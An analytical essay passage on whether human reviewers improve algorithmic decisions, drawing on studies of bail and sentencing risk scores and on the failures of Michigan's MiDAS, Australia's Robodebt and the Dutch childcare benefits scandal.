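Identifying which of those disagreements were mistakes is much harder. To judge whether a bail decision was a mistake, a researcher needs to know what the defendant would have done after release on a signature bond. Court records show this only for defendants who received one, not for those who had to post cash or stay in jail.

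The selective-labels problem arises because a judge's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label". Researchers cannot assume that the people in jail would have behaved like released people with the same score. A judge may have jailed someone because she noticed a gang tattoo in court that no database recorded, and the tattoo may have been a good reason.

The random split in Dane County lets researchers avoid the problem. A commissioner can make two kinds of mistake, giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime (a missed risk) or demanding cash from someone who would not have committed one (needless bail). Researchers can count missed risks from court records. The rate of needless bail is the share of people who would not have offended, minus the share who got a signature bond and did not offend. The first share is unknown, but chance should make it about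 the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's rate of needless bail from the other's.

In the counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes, 211 of 943 people (22.4 per cent) without the printout got a signature bond and committed a new crime, compared with 202 of 948 (21.3 per cent) with it. Missed risks therefore fell by 1.1 percentage points. Another 494 people (52.4 per cent) without the printout got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 503 (53.1 per cent) with it, so needless bail fell by 0.7 points. The combined improvement is just under two points, which chance could easily produce in groups of this size. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in errors for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates. However, a trial this size could miss a real improvement of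 a few points.

The tool was never used without a human decision-maker in the trial, so its own error rate can only be placed between a best and a worst case. Ben-Michael and colleagues still showed that automatically following the tool would have led to more needless bail than the commissioners' decisions did. Whether that makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad needless bail is compared with missing a risk. For missed court dates, the human decisions are clearly better if one case of needless bail counts for at least 1.63 missed risks. For violent crime, they are better even if it counts for only 0.35.

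*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarised the final results of the whole trial for the county. With more cases, the tool's influence on decisions was easier to see. Among people who scored five out of six for new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58 per cent when it was not. But 28 per cent of all people in the printout group and 27 per cent of the others later committed a new crime, a difference that could easily be chance. Days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly either.

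Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores may have sorted people poorly, since those with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail itself may also have very little effect. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of the people arrested would behave differently depending on the kind of bail they got. If so, even a perfect reviewer with a perfect score could not have changed the crime figures much, and the trial's null result is weak evidence about how carefully the commissioners checked.

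Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a May 2018 hearing in which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash from a man with three pending misdemeanour cases who had already missed a court date. The commissioner said it was "a close call" and that he would go along with the risk assessment, which favoured a signature bond. The man came to court two months later with no new crimes, and PBS Wisconsin reports that the tool appeared to have helped. In October, however, he broke his promise. Whether the decision looked like a success depended on when it was judged, so a large number of cases would be better evidence than one.

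### What an override rate leaves out

When the commissioners could see a recommendation, they departed from it in about a quarter of cases. That rate does not prove that review works.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes/no recommendations and 200 of them are wrong. If the reviewer accepts them all, 800 decisions are right. If the reviewer overrides 300 and *c* of those correct a wrong recommendation, the other 300 − *c* turn a right answer into a wrong one, because there are only two possible answers. The number of right decisions is then 800 + *c* − (300 − *c*) = 500 + 2*c*.

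| Overrides that are right (*c*) | Right decisions out of 1,000 | Compared with accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 620 | 180 fewer |
| 150 | 800 | no change |
| 180 | 860 | 60 more |

The top row describes a reviewer whose overrides are unrelated to whether the system is wrong. A fifth of the recommendations are wrong, so 60 of the 300 overrides correct an error by chance and the other 240 introduce one. This reviewer looks busy and independent but makes the decisions much worse overall. Review breaks even only when half the overrides are right, which is hard to achieve when the system is right four times out of five.

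An auditor who looked only at the override rate would see 30 per cent in all three rows. To tell which row matches a real office, the auditor needs to know the correct decisions in the overridden cases, and for bail that raises the selective-labels problem again.

### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed the problem in a 2018 study of bail in New York City, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe at length. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. No judge in the study saw the algorithm. New York suited the study because its bail law focuses on whether the defendant will return to court, so the judges and the algorithm were supposed to be predicting much the same thing.

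Kleinberg and colleagues studied defendants who were assigned to judges more or less at random, and some of those judges were far more lenient than others. Lenient judges released many people whom strict judges would have jailed, and those people's records show roughly how the defendants strict judges jailed would have behaved if released. This comparison doesn't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether their conclusions held under a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

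The judges released people with a 75 per cent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the range of predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest. The judges seemed to be swayed by the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. In the simulation, the algorithm could cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent without increasing jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

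Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions. The model did better at reducing crime than the judges did, probably because it copied their general habits and left out whatever swayed them on a particular day.

These estimates are upper limits, and the simulation does not account for judges resisting the algorithm. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes, and that replacing human decisions where those mistakes occur would be an improvement. Replacing all human decisions might or might not be, depending on how one weighs crime against jail. The effect of a real tool also depends on whether judges follow it. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang 2025) reports research by the Data Collaborative for Justice which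 found that New York City's judges do not follow assessment recommendations and are not consistent across races.

The best evidence on overrides by judges who see a score comes from a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the country to adopt a bail algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied it in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Judges there received a report with two scores from one to six, a recommendation, and details that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and any aggravating factors a pretrial officer had noted. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

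A judge might override the tool because she thinks its score is wrong for a particular defendant, or because she is more lenient than its designers. Angelova and colleagues separated these reasons by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared her with an algorithm that released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differed from the tool only in leniency would do as well as the algorithm. If the defendants she released missed court or got arrested more often than the algorithm's 80 would have, her judgments about individuals made outcomes worse.

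The comparison again needs the missing outcomes, which are what the people in jail would have done if released. When Angelova and colleagues assumed the best and then the worst about everyone in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent. They got a usable answer only by using the near-random assignment of judges to cases, as Kleinberg and colleagues had.

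About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides no better than random ones, much like the reviewer in the top row of the table. These were working judges who could see the whole report, and they often overrode the tool, mostly with harmful results.

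The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm, so skilled review does exist. These better judges had similar politics and experience to the rest, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for people with similar records, but the better judges made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict more. They also became harsher after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, while the better judges did not. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors, including race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

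The objection that the weaker judges were competently pursuing some other goal is fairly weak for bail, though much stronger for sentencing. In bail cases, Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, and when they looked separately at defendants of different ages and races. The law in that city also requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

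In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterward, and misconduct rates barely changed. Earlier research suggested that people use algorithms more discerningly when they must answer for the result, but the effect evidently depends on what they must answer for. Voters hear about defendants who commit crimes after release but seldom about those who were jailed needlessly.

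### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving risk scores to people convicted of nonviolent felonies so that judges could divert those with the lowest risk from prison and jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) evaluated the policy in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, and most of the detail here comes from their 2019 working version.

Their main test of whether judges paid attention to the recommendation compared people just below the cut-off score with people just above it. The two groups are nearly alike, but only those below the cut-off are recommended for diversion, so a sudden gap in their sentences must come from the recommendation. People just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, but judges diverted fewer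 than half of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of the whole policy by comparing offenders who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the policy began. Overall incarceration for nonviolent offenders stayed the same, but judges shifted prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones. This should have reduced reoffending if the scores added to what judges already knew. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of a reduction, and judges seemed to use the tool less over time.

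How judges treat young defendants explains much of this. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so young defendants get high risk scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and their sentence length by 12 per cent, relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed its recommendations, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 per cent.

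A judge who is lenient with a teenager who has a high risk score may be making a good sentencing decision even if the teenager is likely to reoffend. Measuring whether overrides improve decisions requires agreement on what the right decision is, and in sentencing people often disagree. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier researchers, including Kleinberg and colleagues, overstated what algorithms could achieve by counting some deliberate leniency as error. In their published paper, they conclude that strictly following the scores would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Someone has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, because the score can't determine it.

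Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths. The gap did grow in the courts that responded most to the tool. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges were also more likely to use their discretion to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a black defendant who had the same score.

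### Caseworkers, volunteers and selective adherence

Bail and sentencing studies share a weakness as tests of automation bias: nobody can identify a particular score that the case file contradicted. Skitka's flight experiment, described earlier, avoided this problem by planting false prompts. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault accidentally created a similar test.

Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse need a closer look, and a program gives them a score to help. For a time, the program miscalculated some of the inputs about families' earlier contact with child services. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when this error had made it wrong.

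This is the most encouraging result in the literature on human review. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes it to the staff having enough autonomy to look up the correct history in the county's own data systems and take it into account. In effect, they were comparing the score with the data behind it. Loomis's judge could do that for the number of arrests, but even a hotline worker who could see every record could not have noticed that the formula gave one of them too much weight. The result supports giving reviewers the underlying file and the authority to act on it, but it doesn't show that they can detect faults the file doesn't reveal.

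Human discretion also reduced a racial gap on a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, according to a study described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Call screeners looked at each family's situation as a whole and adjusted for what the tool left out, which made the gap between black and white children's screening rates smaller than it would have been under the algorithm alone.

Laboratory experiments allow more control because researchers can show the same case with and without advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise two from 2019. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people with the advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms for both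 black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants it affected the two groups differently.

These experiments probably make human judgment look better than it is in practice. Participants typically read a short description containing only relevant facts, while a judge also sees police reports, victims' statements and a defendant who may look sullen or remorseful. On the other hand, online volunteers have no training and face no consequences if the person described reoffends. The results are better evidence of how people combine their own guess with a number than of how often a judge would do so.

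Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022) called officials' uneven use of advice "selective adherence" to distinguish it from automation bias. The difference affects how to design a check. Slowing officials down or reminding them that the system makes mistakes might counter automation bias, because officials with that bias rely too heavily on the system whoever the case is about. Officials who adhere selectively already doubt the system, but only when its advice is not what they expected.

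Suppose a caseworker receives 100 fraud flags about immigrants and 100 about everyone else, and 20 in each batch are wrong. He accepts every flag in the first batch and dismisses half of the second after a quick look. His override rate of 25 per cent looks healthy, but all 20 wrongly flagged immigrants lose their benefits. A supervisor would have to compare the two batches to notice the difference. The Virginia findings show a similar pattern, since judges were more likely to be lenient despite a high score when the defendant was white. The findings can't prove the judges' motive, because the judges may have known things about the defendants that the researchers did not. A better test would give officials identical files and identical advice and change only the person's apparent background.

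### How much influence the scores have

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance by judges. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which Jodi Viljoen and colleagues found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted such tools. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more weight on the null result from Dane County.

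Other studies support the first half of their conclusion. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) found that pretrial detention in Travis County, Texas, fell by 8.5 per cent when the county began using scores, but that the effect disappeared within about two months. The tools' influence shrank over time in both Virginia and Texas, whereas it would be expected to grow if judges were becoming dependent on them.

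But an average can hide a large effect on the cases that were in doubt. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases and not in others. Albright estimates that a recommendation for leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions had not and the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant.

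Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the official tool's recommendation to release. Stevenson and Doleac suggest a similar explanation for an unexpected result in Virginia, where sex offenders' risk scores authorised only longer sentences, yet sentences fell on average. Judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends harms a judge far more than jailing someone who would not have reoffended, and a low score may have protected them from blame for being lenient.

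Studies of accuracy can easily miss reliance of this kind, where a judge uses the score as cover. The judge may have examined the case with care and may even be right, but can still shift responsibility to the tool, which nobody can hold to account. This weakens one part of accountability, bearing the consequences of a decision, even where the decision itself improves.

*Risk Assessment as Policy* also provides a clear counterexample to the claim about over-reliance, although it involves officers, not judges. It examines a government detention tool that stopped recommending release altogether in June 2017. If officers had been judging each case for themselves, they should have disagreed with the tool much more often once it began recommending detention for people it would previously have recommended releasing. Their disagreements rose only slightly, and supervisors then offset part of that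 increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release, so the second layer of human review brought outcomes closer to the tool's recommendations.

It is fair to say that American judges show no sign of over-relying on bail and sentencing scores, but hardly anyone has tested them with scores known to be wrong. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges would have made fewer prediction errors if they had relied on the tool more. Neither finding shows that an agency's own staff will check a fraud flag properly.

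### How far the American evidence reaches

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that the good studies cover a few tools in a handful of mostly American settings. Some features of those settings make it easier to judge independently than elsewhere. A bail commissioner hears a prosecutor and usually a defence lawyer, at least one of whom has a reason to attack the recommendation. By law, the decision is hers. A benefits officer reviewing a fraud flag typically works alone from a screen, has a manager who counts closed cases, and hears from the claimant only after the money has stopped. The detention officers' situation seems closer to the benefits officer's than to the commissioner's.

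Caseworkers can also have an advantage over judges, depending on the kind of output they review. A bail score is a forecast, but a flag for undeclared wages concerns the past, so a caseworker who checks the payslips can refute a false one in five minutes. Hotline staff in Allegheny County could similarly consult the real case history. Poor results from bail judges therefore don't mean that review must fail where the facts are available and the reviewer has time to read them.

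Greater accuracy can make human review less effective. The American tools are mediocre predictors, and judges who see them fail have some reason to stay sceptical. But a reviewer gets very little practice at finding errors when a system is right 99 times in 100. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes research in which people's early experiences with a system strongly shaped how they used it later, so a caseworker whose first few hundred outputs were all correct may be badly prepared to catch a later error.

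Risk scores are also unusually easy to set aside. The commissioner in Dane County could disregard the printout and still have the police officer's account of the arrest. Someone who reads a machine's summary instead of the file has no such independent account, and editing a machine's draft means starting from the machine's conclusion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left summaries and drafting out of their review, so their finding about over-reliance does not extend to either.

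## Benefit and debt systems in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. For almost two years, the program looked for mismatched records and, in most of the cases it flagged, issued a finding of fraud without any decision by staff. A caseworker who has a claimant's payslips can refute a false flag for undeclared wages in minutes, but the agency often had only a quarterly total from the employer.

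### How MiDAS found fraud

MiDAS was a simple program that followed "logic trees". *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes these as fixed chains of rules that the agency wrote and a contractor coded. The program compared employers' records with what claimants had reported while on benefits. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used paper. If no reply came, the program recorded that the claimant had knowingly lied.

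Claimants who replied could still be found to have committed fraud, because some of the multiple-choice answers triggered that finding even when the claimant also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. Fraud requires intent, which the program could not assess. Claimants then got two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and neither explained why the agency thought they had acted deliberately. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. The agency billed Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five, for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the program issued a demand for payment, and the state could then take tax refunds and wages.

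Many mismatches came from the way the agency handled wages. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in another opinion that MiDAS spread a quarter's income evenly over the weeks, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. Khadija Cole's notice listed wages of exactly $733.45 for each of 13 weeks in 2014, and an overpayment of exactly $362 for each. Anyone who read the notice could have guessed that the weekly wages were a total divided by 13. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so the accusation may have been true, but her case suggests that the agency made it without evidence of what she had earned in any particular week.

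Northern Express (2025) describes another claimant, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. The agency asked for weekly earnings, so she reported half of each payment. Her employer reported her actual weekly earnings, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned what had triggered the accusation only at the end.

### What the caseworkers caught

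The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93 per cent of its automated fraud findings were wrong, comes from an early count. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had reviewed 22,427 cases by January 2017 and overturned 20,965 of them. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final figures, which are somewhat lower and also cover cases that went to an investigator.

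| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone, early count | 22,427 | 93% |
| Program alone, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases were not assigned to investigators at random, and investigators may have received those with better evidence, so they did not necessarily remove about half of the errors. Even if they did help, the state later reversed more than four in ten of the findings they had handled.

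Staff used the same logic trees as the program. If a claimant had not answered the questionnaire, an employee who followed the rules had to find fraud, just as the program did. Michelle Davison's case shows how little difference an employee's involvement could make. Staff names appear beside almost every step in her file. The agency sent the questionnaire to an address in Flint where, as she recalled, she probably no longer lived, and the post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. She then phoned the agency with a new address, but nobody resent the questionnaire, and two weeks later the agency issued another fraud finding. She won a late appeal in 2017.

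The file also did not always show reliably who had made a decision. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's case, but the court pointed out that the system's log showed automatic changes at each stage, seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The agency's consultant, CSG, had advised that examiners should review the program's recommendations, but that any examiner who disagreed with one should need a manager's approval. This would make it easier to confirm a fraud finding than to reject it. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", though that reluctance may have been the most useful check the agency had.

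The reversal rates need care because a reversed fraud finding does not mean that the benefits were correct. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The distinction matters when the penalty is four times the debt. Someone who misreads a form and is overpaid $500 may fairly owe that money back, but shouldn't also owe a $2,000 fraud penalty.

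### Bauserman's lawsuit

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits in Michigan from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused him of concealing information and billed him $19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), he protested online by the deadline, but the state's hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later, the agency, having finally reviewed the information he had submitted, declared its findings void, and it then returned his money.

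Bauserman continued with a class action for damages. The state argued that he had sued too late, because the time limit had started with the fraud notices. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the limit started when the agency took a person's property. The ruling let his claim proceed but excluded everyone whose first loss came more than six months before he sued.

The state also argued that claimants already had a remedy in the ordinary appeals process. The justices rejected this argument in 2022 by four votes to three. Ordinary appeals cover whether a person qualified for benefits, but Bauserman complained that the state had taken his property without giving him a proper chance to be heard. The majority held that people can recover money from the state for such a violation unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists.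 Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create a right to damages.

The parties settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. Only 8,205 were eligible for the settlement, and 3,206 of them filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. Those who filed were due more than the state had taken from them. The state had announced $20.8 million in repayments in 2017, so others had already received refunds.

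In the federal case brought by Cahoo and others, an appeals court ruled in 2023 that two agency supervisors were immune and did not have to pay damages. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the court reasoned that the remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took anything, and that no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate. The agency had for a time profited from the penalties. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

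### Income averaging in Australia

Australia used the same kind of averaging on a much larger scale. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme that became known as Robodebt began in 2015 and looked for welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. The Department of Human Services divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly income.

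Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A woman works for the first half of the year and earns $26,000. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the other half, and correctly reports no earnings.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
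| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | Did not claim | $500 |
| Benefit after averaging | Did not claim | $50 |

Averaging moves half of her wages into months when she had none. Her averaged income of $1,000 a fortnight is $900 over the limit, which reduces her calculated benefit by $450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that produces a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

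Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay but goes wrong for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits. It can also understate overpayments. Under the same invented rule, someone who hides earnings of $600 in one fortnight and earns nothing in the next has been overpaid $250, but averaging puts the overpayment at only $200.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that the department's use of averaging did not produce accurate results. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that by then the scheme had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and that several people had taken their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

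### A tribunal that the department ignored

People could challenge these debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent and could overturn the department's decisions. The tribunal worked as intended in the cases that reached it. From 2016, its members questioned the legal basis for averaging, and on 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, issued the first of five decisions explaining why Robodebt was unlawful. A minister gives this account in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* and refers to at least 424 tribunal cases on averaging.

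The department neither appealed Carney's decisions nor changed the scheme to comply with them. The Royal Commission found that it "felt free to reject the reasoning" and kept averaging incomes, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. An appeal would have taken the cases to the tribunal's second tier, where the decisions would have become public. By accepting each defeat, the department avoided publicity and the risk of a more authoritative ruling against it. The person who had appealed no longer owed the debt, but others challenging similar debts had no way of knowing that the argument had worked.

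The manager of the department's appeals branch admitted to the commission that she had read neither a key tribunal ruling nor 2014 legal advice that averaging would be unlawful. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 per employee. The staff had other work, but one person could have noticed the pattern by reading only the cases about averaging.

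The department stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government acknowledged that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful. It accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. Several were meant to prevent officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions again.

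Holding individuals to account took longer. The commission had referred some people for possible civil or criminal action in a chapter that the government kept sealed until 2026. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a strongly partisan outlet, reported that the chapter named five public servants and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. A referral is not a finding of guilt, and Morrison has rejected the commission's criticism of him. The anti-corruption commission finished its own process in March 2026. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, responded in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) by calling for a law on how the public service uses automated decisions.

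### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In Australia, the department ignored the tribunal's correct reading of the law. In the Netherlands, tax officials followed the country's highest administrative court, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, whose reading of the law was a large part of the problem.

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and have to show later that they paid for the care. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model to choose applications for closer inspection. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how an official had to review each high-risk file by hand but was not told why the model had selected it. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

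An official who doesn't know why a file was flagged cannot check whether the reason was a good one, so she can only look for faults in the file. Suppose that 30 per cent of all applications contain a small fault, such as a missing signature or receipt. If a program picked 100 files at random and labelled them high risk, the official would still find faults in about 30 of them, and the program would seem to work. To learn whether the model was useful, the tax authority would have had to mix in some unflagged files without telling officials which were which.

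Besides parents flagged by the risk model, the tax authority investigated whole groups of parents because they used a childcare agency that it suspected of fraud. In both cases, the harm depended heavily on what the law required once an official found a fault.

For years, the tax authority took an all-or-nothing approach, and the court upheld it. A family might have €12,000 in childcare costs, with the benefit covering €10,000 and the parents paying €2,000. If the parents could prove only €1,500 of their payments, the tax authority could reclaim the full €10,000. A proportionate rule would base the benefit on the €11,500 they could account for, so they would keep about €9,583 and repay €417.

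Under the statute, a claimant owed the full amount to be recovered, and the judges took this to mean that officials had no discretion to ask for less. Many parents appealed, but those who argued that officials should have asked for less had almost no chance of winning. District judges who found the result unjust knew that if they ruled for the parent, the tax authority could appeal to the Council of State and win.

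In October 2019 the Council of State changed its interpretation. It held that the tax authority could set the benefit in proportion to the costs parents had paid, and had to weigh the consequences before reclaiming money. Parliament had not changed the relevant wording in the meantime, so the milder reading had presumably been available all along. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the administrative courts had failed to protect parents, and the government resigned in January 2021. Later that year, the Council of State's judicial division reviewed its own record and accepted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

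The law allowed a more lenient reading than the court had given it, as the court's change of mind showed. The judges' strictness was still reasonable to defend, because Parliament had written a strict law, politicians were demanding action against fraud, and courts that soften statutes whenever they dislike the outcome take over the legislature's work. The case also makes it hard to blame the software for everything, since even a perfectly accurate risk model would have sent families with a €500 shortfall to officials who then demanded €10,000.

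### Who has to prove what

All three systems made the claimant prove that the state was wrong. Michigan treated a failure to reply as proof of fraud, though it had often sent its questions to an online account that the person no longer used. An Australian who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from 2010 to show when she had earned her wages. Dutch parents had to account for every euro of their share of childcare costs.

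When records are missing, the errors a system makes depend on which side has the burden of proof. For example, a program might flag 1,000 people, of whom 600 reported their income truthfully and 400 did not. If weekly pay records survive for half of each group, 500 cases can be decided correctly. In the rest, 300 honest people have to pay if the burden is on the claimant, while 200 dishonest people keep the money if the burden is on the agency.

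Michigan decided some fraud cases automatically and others with staff involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures for the cases that had involved staff. Findings based on averaged wages accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals, or roughly 4,900 cases. The US Department of Labor had told the agency to stop using averages in this way, so reviewers now reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. In many of these cases the agency had no more evidence than before, but it no longer counted the missing information against the claimant. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have been working while they claimed.

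Agencies have a fair argument for placing some of the burden of proof on claimants, who know where they worked and can usually get their own payslips more easily than an official can. The argument is persuasive when someone applies for a benefit and the relevant pay is recent. It is much weaker years later, after the person has changed jobs and thrown the payslips away, and very weak when the state accuses someone of fraud. If the state must prove its case, some dishonest people will escape, much as some ineligible people keep their payments while they wait for the hearing that *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires.

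Shifting the burden of proof onto claimants also weakens human review. A reviewer has to look for evidence to decide whether a claimant worked in a certain week, but only has to check a date if the question is whether the claimant replied within ten days. Even a conscientious reviewer will then reach the same wrong answer as the program.

### Correcting one case and correcting the system

An appeal normally changes the result for the person who brings it and leaves the rule in place. In Michigan, appeals settled 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, while another 62,784 people or cases had a penalty but no appeal. Even if the judges had decided every appeal correctly, more than nine-tenths of the findings would have gone unexamined.

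An agency can therefore lose every appeal and still gain money from invalid debts. If it raises 1,000 invalid debts of $2,000 and 50 people appeal successfully, it gives up $100,000 and can still collect $1.9 million. Its record might even look good, since 95 per cent of its decisions stand. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the officials who handle appeals may close each file without telling the people who run the program.

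Broader correction came from people who could act on many cases at once. In January 2017, a federal judge ordered Michigan to stop collecting from anyone with a fraud finding from the MiDAS period until staff had individually reviewed that person's case and sent a new notice, according to a second Associated Press (2017) report. The state and the claimants' lawyers had agreed to the order. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

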